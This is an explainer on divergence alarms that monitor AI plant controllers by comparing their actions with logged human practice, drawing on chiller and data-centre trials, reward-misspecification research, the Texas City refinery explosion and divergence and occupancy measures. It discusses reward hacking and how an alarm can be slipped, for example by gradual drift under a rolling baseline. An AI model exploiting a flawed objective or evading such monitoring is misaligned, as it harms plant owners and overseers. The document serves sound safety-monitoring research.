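# Using divergence from historical operating practice as an alarm for mis-specified AI objectives

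## What the alarm is meant to catch

A divergence alarm monitors an AI system that runs or helps to run an industrial plant. It compares what the AI does with what people did in similar conditions before the AI was introduced, and goes off when the two differ by more than a set amount. It is meant to catch an AI that competently pursues a wrongly specified goal. However, owners usually buy the AI to find better ways to run the plant, and these also differ from past practice.

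### How an AI system runs a plant

Most such systems repeat a short loop. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that cooled several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the software took readings from thousands of sensors. It used neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, then picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that stayed within a set of safety limits. The local control system checked the chosen actions against its own limits before applying them. An earlier version, from 2016, only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out. The operators learned from the recommendations but found carrying them out too much work. By 2018 the software controlled the cooling directly, with a human override.

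Industry still uses both arrangements. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models at chemical sites in Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions, which operators review before adjusting anything. Steam use in one distillation fell by about 6% after operators got a dashboard built on such a model. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to the vendor, Yokogawa (2025), several AI agents control the removal of acid gas directly. Its early results, from before it had finished its detailed evaluation, show 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gas). Direct control is probably still the exception, since *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry.

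*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed account. Reinforcement learning is a method by which software learns from experience which actions lead to a high score. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, applied it to chiller plants, where chillers cool the water that cools a building's air. The software used 50 measurements to set 12 values, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps running. Its score for each five-minute step was the negative of the energy the plant had used.

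That score is the *objective*, or reward function, the quantity an AI system's builders have it maximise or minimise. The *policy* is the rule a person or machine follows to pick an action in each situation. In two three-month trials, the AI and the plant's existing rule program took control on alternate days. The AI used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, which seems right.

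### Mis-specified objectives

Nobody at either site wanted only low energy use, which they could have achieved by switching the plant off. Designers add their other goals as extra terms in the objective or as constraints, and the list gets long. Luo and colleagues needed 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) had to balance operating cost, security of supply, efficiency, wear and carbon dioxide emissions in the heating network of a research factory. Several of these have no price, so someone has to decide how much a degree of missing heat should count against a euro of gas.

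A *mis-specified objective* omits, misweighs or wrongly measures something its owners care about, so scoring well on it can cause harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts these errors into three kinds and illustrates them with examples from road traffic. All three also apply to plants.

- Misweighting: the objective has the right items in the wrong proportions. A traffic controller whose penalty for acceleration is too small will underrate carbon emissions. In a heating network, a designer who sets too small a penalty for starting and stopping the engines may get a controller that cycles them all day to catch the hours when electricity sells well.
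- A wrong measure of the right concept, which Pan and colleagues call ontological misspecification. A city might measure congestion by average vehicle speed when what people mind is the length of their commute. A chiller plant exists to keep people comfortable, but its designer may represent comfort by the temperature of the water leaving the plant. A room with a jammed valve can be stifling while that temperature stays perfect.
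- Too narrow a scope. A city that monitors only its highways can push the congestion on to local streets. In a chiller plant, cooling towers shed the heat outdoors, and the harder they work, the less power the chillers need. If the objective covers only the chillers' meter, the AI can score well by running the tower fans flat out, whatever that does to the total bill.

Leaving a consideration out of the objective entirely does not quite fit this scheme. One can treat it as misweighting with a weight of zero, but Pan and colleagues classify an epidemic-control objective that ignored political cost as ontological. The classification matters less than whether the flaw does harm. Four of the nine flawed objectives in their simulations did not lower the true score, so an alarm could correctly detect a flaw that does no harm.

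### The idea of the alarm

Owners often can't check an objective by measuring whether they are getting what they really want. Wear may take years to show, and a missing backup machine matters only when another machine fails.

The alarm relies on *logged operation*, the plant's existing record of its conditions and of what human operators did in them. Engineers use that record to build a *baseline*, a model of normal practice. A *departure* is a difference between what the AI does and what the baseline gives for similar conditions. When the measured departure passes a threshold, the system raises a divergence alarm. Someone must then investigate and may return the plant to the old controls. Pan and colleagues proposed a closely related method for settings where the true reward is not observed. It starts with a policy that people have already judged acceptable and flags other policies by their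 distance from it.

So the method doesn't require measuring the true aim. The historical record may also reflect constraints nobody wrote down. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could easily tell whether a given situation broke a constraint, but they found it very hard to list all the constraints in advance because they had never had to think about their work that way. For example, an operator might always keep a spare pump running because of a breakdown one hot summer. The reason may never have been written down, but the habit is in the data, so an AI that drops it will diverge from the record. A checklist of constraints would catch this only if someone had thought to include the spare pump.

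Luo and colleagues did something similar by hand. They regularly compared the AI's decisions with those of the old rule program, partly to check that the AI was working properly. Several times they found that the constraints forbade actions that the rule program had taken and that the AI would also have taken if allowed, so the team and Trane relaxed the constraints. This is decent evidence that comparison with past practice can uncover specification errors in a working plant. It is weaker evidence that comparison can catch the opposite error, a missing item, which is what the alarm is for. The comparison was also with a program, which reflected people's experience only indirectly.

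### Four causes of a departure

An AI may depart from past practice because it has a better method, because its objective is flawed, because a model or sensor is faulty, or because circumstances have changed.

Cases where an AI diverged from past practice because it had found a better method are easy to document. Google's data-centre operators told Gamble and Gao that they had learned from the AI's recommendations to spread the cooling load across more equipment rather than less. One operator was impressed that the later system made colder water than normal in winter to save energy. Google reported that savings against historical performance grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months. In trials by Luo and colleagues, the AI often chose very different settings from the old program's for the water that carries heat from the chillers to the towers. On average it made this water colder, which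 increased the load on the towers but reduced it on the chillers, and total plant power fell. A divergence alarm with a tight enough threshold would have gone off in all of these cases.

A flawed objective produces departures from historical practice because optimisation tends to remove habits that use energy without improving the score. Such a habit may have been there to protect something the objective leaves out.

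Faulty models and sensors can make an AI act badly even when its objective is sound. Lademann and colleagues trained a controller in a simulation calibrated against the real heating network. In simulation, its operating cost was 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rule-based controller. In three days on the real network, it did slightly worse, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its deviation below the target temperature was 3.5 degrees against 1.1. The test was short, though, and the two real-world runs started from different conditions. A sensor fault can also make a correct action look wrong. At one of the sites that Luo and colleagues studied, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the master thermometer on the supply line. The AI could therefore set that chiller to 47°F and still deliver water at the 45°F supply limit. An engineer who saw only the setting would have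 called it a violation.

The historical record goes out of date when circumstances change. Mineral scale and biofilm foul a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years, and a cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Lademann and colleagues also mention new components and new energy pricing. A controller that responds correctly to a new tariff will diverge from the log, because the operators whose actions were logged never faced that tariff.

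The alarm gives the same signal in all four cases because it measures the distance between two ways of running a plant, not the cause of that distance. A single divergence can also have several causes. The controller in the heating network kept its heat store permanently active, switching between charging and discharging, and never ran one of the two engines that produce both heat and electricity. Its operation differed fundamentally from the rule-based strategy and failed to exploit the changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to the lack of forecasts, the reward weights combined with delayed returns, and a setting that gave too little weight to future rewards. Of these, only the reward weights are clearly a case of a mis-specified objective, and whether the setting for future rewards also counts is debatable.

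### An invented example: the chilled-water plant

Suppose a hypothetical plant has two identical chillers and an AI whose objective counts only electricity. In the log, operators ran both chillers at about 48% load and sent out water at 7°C. In the same conditions, the AI runs one chiller at about 96% load and sends out water at 9°C, using 12% less power.

The saving is plausible. Warmer chilled water reduces lift, the temperature difference a chiller has to work against. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Chilled water plant optimization strategies can be deployed through traditional programmed sequence* says that warmer water also needs more pumping, but the chiller's savings typically outweigh this. *CCSM Measures for Central Chiller Plants* gives a rule of thumb of 1.7% of compressor electricity saved per degree Fahrenheit, so two degrees Celsius would save about 6%. The rest has to come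 from shutting down the second chiller, which is less certain. At a plant that Luo and colleagues measured, one chiller used less power than two at a light load and more than two at a heavy load. In the invented plant, one chiller at 96% load still uses less power than two.

The operators may have been wasteful. *Feature Engineering Approach to Building Load Prediction* (2025) describes conventional chiller sequencing as a strategy that ensures the plant can always meet the cooling load, without considering efficiency. Running two machines at half load could be a cautious habit of this kind, whose cost no one ever calculated.

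The objective may instead omit wear and the loss of a running backup, neither of which the electricity meter records. When both chillers run at 48%, either can carry the whole load at 96% if the other trips, and the building stays cool. When one chiller runs alone at 96%, a trip leaves the building without cooling until the idle machine starts. The working chiller also runs close to its limit whenever it is on.

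Real plants are designed and run with redundancy and switching in mind. Luo and colleagues point out that large plants often have several chillers, partly for redundancy. *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) explains that engineers choose the load thresholds for adding or dropping a chiller partly to avoid frequent switching. Luo and colleagues allowed no chiller to cycle more than once every two hours. They also used hand-written rules, rather than the learned model, to set the number of running chillers, because the model would have had to predict much further ahead.

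The remaining causes could also apply to the hypothetical plant. A flow meter that reads low could make one chiller look sufficient when it is not. Alternatively, the second chiller may have been there to guarantee cooling for a clinic that moved out last year, so that protection is no longer needed. A log of loads, temperatures and power does not record the reasons for the operators' choice.

### False alarms, missed flaws and rates

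A *false alarm* is a divergence alarm that goes off when the objective is sound. An alarm caused by a broken flow meter is therefore false, even though it was useful to find the fault. A *missed flaw* is a mis-specified objective that sets off no alarm, perhaps because the AI happens to act much as the operators did.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that set off the alarm. An engineer can measure it by testing the alarm on controllers with sound objectives. When the alarm goes off, an operator wants to know its *precision*, the share of alarms that point to a real flaw in the objective. Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases checked that have mis-specified objectives. If such cases are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low, because there are so many more sound cases than flawed ones.

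All of these figures also depend on what counts as a case, which could be, for example, one controller over a year or each decision the controller makes. Luo and colleagues' system produced around 300 data points a day. An alarm that tests each one has around 300 chances a day to misfire, and control room staff may already receive more alarms than they can answer.

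## The record of human operation as a baseline

Much of what a divergence alarm catches or misses depends on how an engineer turns the plant's log into a baseline.

### From raw logs to a baseline

Building the baseline means choosing a period of the log, removing the upsets, grouping the remaining records by operating condition, and modeling what the operators did in each group.

The baseline period should be long enough to include heatwaves, holidays and breakdowns, yet recent enough that the equipment has not changed. Often no period meets both conditions. For example, the pumps may have been replaced since the last severe heatwave.

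Upsets are times when a machine has tripped, a sensor has failed or a crew is bringing a unit back into service. People act differently during upsets, so including them makes the baseline less representative of ordinary running, but excluding them leaves it with no data on the situations in which a badly directed AI could do the most harm. Someone also has to decide what counts as an upset. If the crew treated an odd event as routine, nobody marked it, and it stays in the data as normal practice.

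Grouping records by operating conditions lets the engineer compare similar situations. In the invented chilled-water plant, the groups might depend on outdoor temperature, humidity, cooling load, electricity price, hour of the day and the number of machines in working order. Dividing each of these into five bands makes 15,625 groups. A year of five-minute data contains about 105,000 records, so the average group holds fewer than seven. Since a plant spends most of its time in a few common conditions, many groups will hold none. Wider bands put more records in each group but mix situations in which operators had good reason to act differently. A statistical model can fill the gaps using records from neighbouring conditions, but the baseline it produces there is only a guess about what operators would have done.

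The simplest way to model the actions is to count them. If N(s) is the number of records in condition s, and N(s, a) is the number of those in which operators took action a, the baseline probability of a in s is N(s, a) / N(s). Suppose the log has 400 records of hot, humid afternoons, and the operators ran two chillers in 340 of them and one in 60. The baseline is then 85% for two chillers and 15% for one. But 400 five-minute records cover only 33 hours, which could be a single heatwave with one or two operators on duty, so the records may not be independent. If operators choose one chiller 15% of the time, a log with only three independent records has a 61% chance (0.85 cubed) of never showing that choice, and the baseline would then give it a probability of zero.

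Operators also differ from one another. All 60 single-chiller records may have come from one shift, for example. Averaging the 400 records gives 1.85 chillers, which no operator has ever run. Keeping the full spread of records avoids this problem, but then an AI could copy the most careless operator on the site without being flagged as unusual. The engineer could use only the best operators' records, if those operators can be identified.

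The operators' reasons for acting are probably the hardest part to record. Operators respond to a noisy bearing, a call from maintenance or a storm forecast. If the log includes none of these, their actions can seem to vary by chance when the readings are identical. Suppose the operators ran one chiller on those 60 occasions only because a mechanic had asked them to rest the other. An AI that runs one chiller every day would match 15% of the record, but not for the same reason.

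### Preferences that nobody stated

Even so, a record of human activity arguably contains preferences that no one wrote down. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the fact that a designer must specify both what a robot should do and the much larger set of things it should not do. Designers forget the prohibitions because their surroundings already satisfy them.

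*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) gives an example in which Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been moving about the room for some time without breaking the vase. Relatively few ways of moving about would have left it intact, which suggests that she cares about it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the carpet beside a paved path is still pristine, presumably because people have avoided walking on it. In the same way, if a plant has always kept a spare pump running, that suggests its operators care about having one.

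Shah and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the present state, s₀. For each candidate set of preferences, θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended in s₀ if Alice had held those preferences. It picks the θ that makes s₀ most probable and adds the resulting reward to the one the designer specified. In small simulated rooms, the robot avoided the vase. In another test, it harvested apples without being told to, because the basket already had apples in it when the test began.

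For comparison, the team also tested a robot that penalised any difference from the state it first observed. In a room with a toy train running round a track, this robot immediately broke the train, which kept the train's position constant, even though people had never cared where the train was. A baseline that weights every logged quantity equally could fail in the same way.

The method assumes that Alice is nearly rational, meaning that she chooses almost at random when her options differ little in value and almost always takes the best one when it is much better. The algorithm also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, a rough estimate of how long she has been acting in it, and a list of features that might matter. Shah and colleagues call the assumptions of known dynamics and hand-coded features unrealistic. For a plant, the most worrying assumption is near-rationality.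 If operators ran two chillers because their predecessors did, the method would infer that they preferred running two.

Several of the tests bear directly on plant logs.

- When the vase stood well away from any sensible route of Alice's, its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The algorithm gave it almost no weight and the robot broke it. Likewise, operators may never have run a plant near some danger, so their record contains no sign that they would avoid it.
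- Alice had used one of two batteries to keep the train going. The algorithm concluded that she wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries, since the evidence hardly separated the two. The robot still behaved correctly, but the reason it had inferred was partly wrong.
- Assuming too short a past made the results worse. Assuming too long a past did little harm to inferences about what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence, but it weakened inferences about tasks. Someone who collects two apples in 100 steps does not seem to want apples much.

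*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the hand-coded features and known dynamics with learned models, and reproduced specific skills in simulated robots from a single observed state. That state came from an optimal policy for the skill, though, which is easier to learn from than the actions of tired operators on a night shift. Plant logs have one advantage over the data used in both experiments, because they contain years of actions and not only the state those actions left behind.

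### Golden batches

Chemical plants have used their own history as a norm for decades, without any theory of preferences. Many products come from batch processes, in which operators load a vessel, run it for a set time and empty it. Golden batch monitoring compares each new run with past good ones. In *Monitoring Batch Processes Using Multiway Principal Component Analysis*, Nomikos and MacGregor described a statistical version that needs only a database of successful batches, from which it builds a "fingerprint". The method detects any deviation from normal behaviour but does not identify the cause.

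A year later, in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, Nomikos and MacGregor (1995) applied it to a DuPont reactor that makes a batch of polymer in about two hours. SPC, or statistical process control, means charting a process against its own normal variation. The laboratory's quality result usually arrived at least 12 hours after a batch finished, too late to correct the next one. The data covered 55 batches, each with ten measurements at 100 moments, or 1,000 numbers per batch. Because those numbers tend to move together, the method compresses them into a few summary scores. A batch looks unusual if its scores are far from those of the other batches or leave too much of its behaviour unexplained.

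Their batch-by-batch results give this tally:

| Quality of the product | Batch looked normal | Batch looked unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 36 | 6 |
| Unacceptable or borderline | 4 | 9 |

The 36 batches in the top left became the baseline. The table shows how the method sorted the same data it was fitted to, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would do on new batches. The paper tests two batches from outside the baseline. One was good and triggered no alarm. The other gave a borderline product, and the chart signalled an abnormality a little over halfway through, when four measurements drifted together for a while and then recovered.

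Four bad batches looked normal because the cause, possibly poor raw material, did not show up in the ten measurements. At another plant, the method missed an important problem with the product's surface because none of the instruments measured anything related to surface chemistry. A divergence alarm could likewise miss an AI whose objective omits something the plant does not measure.

The six unusual batches with acceptable quality are harder to judge. Most belonged to a consecutive run that included bad batches, and Nomikos and MacGregor wanted someone to investigate them. They also doubted that a single laboratory measurement could capture every aspect of quality. They describe a clearer false alarm elsewhere. When something goes wrong during a batch, the automatic controllers can compensate and save the product, but the monitor still flags the batch because the controllers had to correct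 more than usual. Such a monitor would also flag an AI that responded well to a rare disturbance.

Batches are also harder to compare if operators choose when to move to the next stage, because the batches then take different lengths of time and no longer line up moment by moment. The DuPont process was well automated, which made the comparison easier than it would be at many plants.

With golden batch monitoring, DuPont could also check each past batch against a laboratory result before adding it to the baseline. Owners who use a divergence alarm often have no such result, so they have to judge past operation by whether anything visibly went wrong.

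### The start-ups at Texas City

The usual way of starting one unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was dangerous, but nothing had gone visibly wrong enough for anyone to stop it. On 23 March 2005, an explosion during a start-up killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes what happened.

The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated light liquid hydrocarbons from heavy ones. Its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. When the liquid rose above that span, operators had no ready way of knowing how much the tower held. The written procedure was to fill the tower to a reading of 50%, about 6.5 feet, and leave the outlet valve on automatic so that heavy liquid flowed to storage.

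The night crew filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%, when the true level was about 13 feet. One high-level alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but a backup alarm never sounded. The day operator resumed the start-up with the outlet valve closed, so liquid flowed into the tower for three hours without draining. He saw a reading of 97% and thought it normal because he could not recall a start-up with a level as low as 50%. The faulty transmitter then showed the level falling, which operators expected as a tower warmed up. At 1:04 p.m. it read 78%, or 7.9 feet, when the liquid stood at 158 feet. Ten minutes later, the tower overflowed. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapour ignited, most likely at an idling diesel truck.

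Investigators then examined the computer records of 19 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the fatal one.

| | Written procedure | The 19 start-ups | 23 March 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower level | 50% reading | Above the transmitter's range in 15, for over an hour in 8 | Above the range |
| Outlet valve | Automatic | Frequently manual | Manual, closed for most of the start-up |
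| Heating rate | At most 50°F an hour | Over 100°F an hour in a majority, over 150°F in 6 | 73°F an hour |
| Temperature of liquid returning from the furnace | 275°F | Above 275°F in a majority, over 290°F in 5 | Up to 307°F |
| Tower pressure | Alarm at 32 psi | Above the alarm setting in 14 | Up to 63 psi |

Only one of the 19 start-ups kept both the level within the transmitter's range and the pressure within its alarm limits. *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) gave an earlier count of 16 previous start-ups, 13 of them with excess liquid. The final report supersedes that count.

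The operators kept the level in the tower high and controlled the valve by hand because the level swung widely during start-ups, and if the bottom ran dry, the loss of flow could damage the furnace. Across the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for little more than five. The log therefore contained an unstated preference for protecting the furnace, much as Shah and colleagues would predict. It contained no comparable sign that the operators wanted to avoid overfilling because, as CSB concluded, they did not know how dangerous a high level was.

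Nobody treated any of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal or investigated them. Engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of the deviations, although managers had access to the data. Safety specialists call this the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a rule, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes ordinary practice. At Texas City, the procedure was also outdated. It did not tell operators how to handle the swings in level, and experienced operators passed on their own methods to newer ones.

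Suppose an engineer had built a baseline in early 2005 from the 18 earlier start-ups. None had been labelled an upset, so all 18 would have stayed in. Keeping only those within the limits would have left one at most. With all 18 included, the norm would have been a tower filled past the top of its scale, a valve often on manual and a heating rate about twice the permitted maximum. The alarm would have gone off for an AI that followed the written procedure but not for one that overfilled the tower. Even on the day of the explosion, the tower was heated more slowly than in most previous start-ups. An alarm that compared the liquid entering the tower with the liquid leaving it might have done better, since three hours of filling with no outflow was probably extreme even for this unit.

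An alarm about an AI that followed the procedure exactly might have been justified, because the AI could have let the tower run dry and shut down the furnace. But an investigator would have found 18 start-ups without an explosion and might well have told the AI to copy them.

Written records would not have helped much. The night crew did not tick off any steps. Their logbook entry about the tower, "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with," left the day operator thinking that only the tower held liquid, when the pipes and heat exchangers were full too. A supervisor initialled alarm checks as complete, though most had not been done. Better logs are possible. In the 1990s, BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland found that some operators wrote a lot and others hardly anything. Structured logbooks with required headings led operators to record more about safety and maintenance.

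The easiest protection is to compare the baseline with the written procedures and safe limits before using it on an AI. Someone should investigate any differences. This comparison would have exposed the problem at Texas City, even with no AI in the plant.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline comes from one period, usually before the AI took over, so it goes out of date as the plant changes. Nomikos and MacGregor say that any change in the process requires a new model, and even routine maintenance can be enough. Workers cleaned the DuPont reactor every several hundred batches, which changed how it transferred heat and made the model unsuitable for the first few batches after each cleaning. New equipment or a new electricity tariff could keep setting off the alarm until someone rebuilt the baseline.

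A rolling baseline uses the most recent stretch of operation, updated daily. It adjusts to new equipment and prices, but once the AI is in charge, the AI's own behaviour gradually replaces the operators' in the baseline. In the invented chilled-water plant, operators sent out water at 7°C and the AI sends it out at 9°C. Suppose the alarm compares the AI's setting with the average of the previous 90 days and goes off when the gap exceeds 1°C. The gap starts at 2°C, but after 45 days half the window is AI data, the average has risen to 8°C and the alarm stops. After 90 days the gap is zero, although the objective hasn't changed and may still omit wear and backup.

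Gradual change is worse, because the alarm may never go off. If the AI raises the temperature by 0.01°C a day, the temperature stays less than half a degree above its 90-day average throughout the rise. After 200 days, it has moved the full 2°C. An alarm with the same threshold but a fixed baseline would have gone off soon after day 100.

One compromise is to rebuild the baseline only after a documented change to the plant, use only records of human operation, and have a named person approve the new version. But after the AI has run the plant for a year, there may be no records of people running it under a new tariff. The owners could hand control back to the operators on some days, much as Luo and colleagues alternated their AI with the old rule program. Doing this one day in ten would cost roughly a tenth of the savings, and it works only while the staff still know how to run the plant.

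The approval step also works only if people follow it. BP's policy at Texas City required a hazard review before anyone modified a start-up procedure, but the CSB found that managers let operators and supervisors add, remove and alter steps without that review.

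## Measuring how far the AI has departed

The alarm goes off when the AI's distance from the baseline exceeds a threshold, so an engineer has to choose a formula for that distance. The choice matters because two formulas can rank the same AIs in opposite orders. Some formulas compare the actions that the AI and the operators choose in similar conditions. Others compare the conditions the plant ends up in, or the pattern of its instrument readings.

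### Distances between choices of action

Take a single operating condition. Let Q(a) be the baseline probability that operators choose action a in that condition, and P(a) the probability that the AI does. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over all the actions. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by how often the AI chooses that action. KL is zero when the AI's probabilities match the operators', and it is measured in nats.

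Suppose operators chose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the AI chooses each half the time. A contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.29, to the divergence, and B contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.80. The total is 0.51 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37. Putting the AI's distribution first, as in the first calculation, gives more weight to actions the AI takes often and operators took rarely, which are probably what an alarm should look for.

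The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ [P(a) − Q(a)]² / Q(a)

In the example, chi-squared is 0.16/0.9 + 0.16/0.1, or 1.78. It equals the average of P(a)/Q(a) over the AI's actions, minus one. An action that the AI takes 100 times as often as the operators did enters that average as 100, whereas in KL it enters as ln 100, about 4.6. Chi-squared is therefore much more sensitive than KL to actions that operators almost never took.

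Pan and colleagues built their detectors on two other measures, neither of which can become infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their average, M, and is ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M). Their Hellinger distance is ½Σ(√P(a) − √Q(a))², which many textbooks call the squared Hellinger distance.

Now let the AI use an action C, absent from the log, 1% of the time.

| Measure | AI: A 50%, B 50% | AI: A 50%, B 49%, C 1% | Largest possible value |
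|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.51 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Chi-squared | 1.78 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.693 |
| Hellinger, as Pan and colleagues define it | 0.106 | 0.108 | 1 |

KL and chi-squared become infinite because both divide by Q(C), which is now zero. Jensen-Shannon stays finite because the average, M, still gives C a probability of 0.5%.

A short log can easily miss an action that operators do take, and an infinite distance would then reflect only the shortage of records. Engineers can avoid infinite distances by giving every unseen action a small probability, but the result depends heavily on the figure they pick. If they give an unseen action C a baseline probability of 0.1%, chi-squared is about 1.8. At 0.01% it is 2.7, and at 0.001% it is 11.7, with no data to decide between them. The bounded measures are also unsatisfactory because they barely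 change when C appears, even if C means opening a relief valve.

All four formulas also ignore how similar two actions are. If operators always set the chilled water to 7.0°C, an AI that always sets it to 7.1°C is at the maximum Jensen-Shannon distance from them, and so is one that always sets it to 15°C. An engineer can group nearby temperatures together, but then the result depends heavily on how wide the groups are.

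### Effective sample size

The further the AI departs from the operators, the less an engineer can learn from the log about whether the AI does better. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating a new policy's results from records of an old one. The usual method gives each logged decision a weight, w = P(a)/Q(a), so that actions the new policy favours count for more. In the example, each A record gets a weight of 0.56 and each B record a weight of 5. In a log of 100 decisions, the 10 B records together have the same weight as the 90 A records, so half of the estimate depends on only 10 records.

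The *effective sample size* measures this loss. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes it as the number of full-information examples one can extract from the logged data, and computes it as

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the 100 decisions, the effective sample size is 100² / 277.8, or about 36. The log therefore gives about as much information as 36 decisions by the AI itself.

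The chi-squared divergence, χ², gives the same figure. Under the operators' policy, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 1 + χ², so the effective share of the data is roughly 1/(1 + χ²). Here that is 1/2.78, or 36%. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) gives this formula and also shows that 1 + χ² is at least e^KL. A KL of 0.51 nats therefore caps the share at 60%, and 3 nats caps it at 5%.

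Small departures multiply when a controller sets several values at once or makes several decisions in a row. The controller that Luo and colleagues tested chose 12 values at once. If the departure in each value alone left 80% of the data, and the choices were independent, the departures together would leave 7%. Five successive decisions like the one between A and B leave only 0.6% of the logged runs. In a simulated problem in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), the measured divergence between two policies was 1.44 to the power of the number of steps, or about 38 after ten steps. In a related test in the same paper, the estimates became more biased as divergence grew, while their variance fell, so an engineer who looked only at their spread would think they were becoming more reliable.

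*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) found that ordinary significance tests were not enough to keep false discoveries rare for policies far from the logged one, which justified also requiring a minimum effective sample size. This extra requirement was seldom necessary for policies close to the logged one.

Effective sample size depends only on the weights and ignores the results. If B always gives the same energy use, for example, ten B records are plenty to estimate it. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes more generally that effective sample size cannot fully describe how accurate an estimate of a particular quantity will be. It can also be high when the log contains nothing about bearing wear, and no weighting will then produce an estimate of wear.

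Owners can settle the energy question fairly quickly by running the AI and reading the electricity meter, but they will learn little about rare breakdowns this way.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports that in finite samples the choice of logging policy, which here means the operators' habits, dramatically affects the bias and variance of the estimates. A crew that always does the same thing leaves no evidence about the alternatives, however many years of records it keeps. For this reason, Luo and colleagues had their AI sometimes favour actions for which its models' energy predictions were uncertain, to generate useful data. A divergence alarm would count these experiments as departures even if nothing is wrong with the objective.

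### Why action distance misleads

A plant may have two identical pumps whose operators used pump 1 as the lead 90% of the time. An AI that uses each pump as the lead half the time diverges from the operators' practice by 0.51 nats at every decision, even though the flow of water is exactly the same.

Suppose a certain valve movement trips the whole plant. Operators made it once in 10,000 five-minute decisions, and the AI makes it once in 100. The KL divergence is only 0.036 nats, about a fourteenth of that for the pumps. But with 288 decisions a day, the daily chance of a trip rises from 3% to 94%. An alarm with a threshold low enough to catch the valve would go off constantly for the pumps.

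Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, use the example of a self-driving car on a road beside a cliff. Slightly raising the chance of a sharp turn hardly changes the distribution of the car's actions, but it can send the car over the edge. They prove that in some environments, a policy can be arbitrarily close to a safe policy in KL divergence and still lose almost all of the attainable reward, while the best policy is arbitrarily far from the safe one.

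Changing the formula doesn't help. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related result for every f-divergence between action distributions, including all four measures above. Whichever one a designer subtracts from a flawed score as a penalty, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalised score and lowers the true reward. In their proof, the policy only doubles a small chance, at each step, of moving from a good state to a bad one it can't leave.

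### Occupancy measures

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing where the policies take the system. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a}]

The term in braces equals 1 whenever the system is in state s at time t and the policy takes action a. E is the average over many runs. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps slightly less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. For a plant that runs continuously, an engineer could ignore the discount and count records.

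The distance between two occupancy measures can be calculated as the sum of the absolute differences, Σ|μ₁(s, a) − μ₂(s, a)|. It is 0 when the policies spend their time identically and 2 when they have no combination of state and action in common. In the valve example, if each restart took hours, the AI's plant would spend much of its time stopped and the operators' plant would not, so the distance would be large. The harmless difference in the pump example would also add to the distance, because the actions differ. Laidlaw and colleagues also use a version that compares only states. With that version, the distance in the pump example would be zero as long as the states don't include which pump is leading.

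A policy's average true reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the share of time it spends in each combination (its occupancy measure) multiplied by the reward there. Two policies in the same plant face the same rewards, so their results can differ only because they divide their time differently. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the difference in results cannot exceed the distance between the occupancy measures. This bound holds for any reward function in that range, including one that nobody has managed to write down, which makes occupancy distance attractive for an alarm about mis-specified objectives. The equivalent guarantee for action distance is weaker by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, because the effects of small differences in action can accumulate over many steps.

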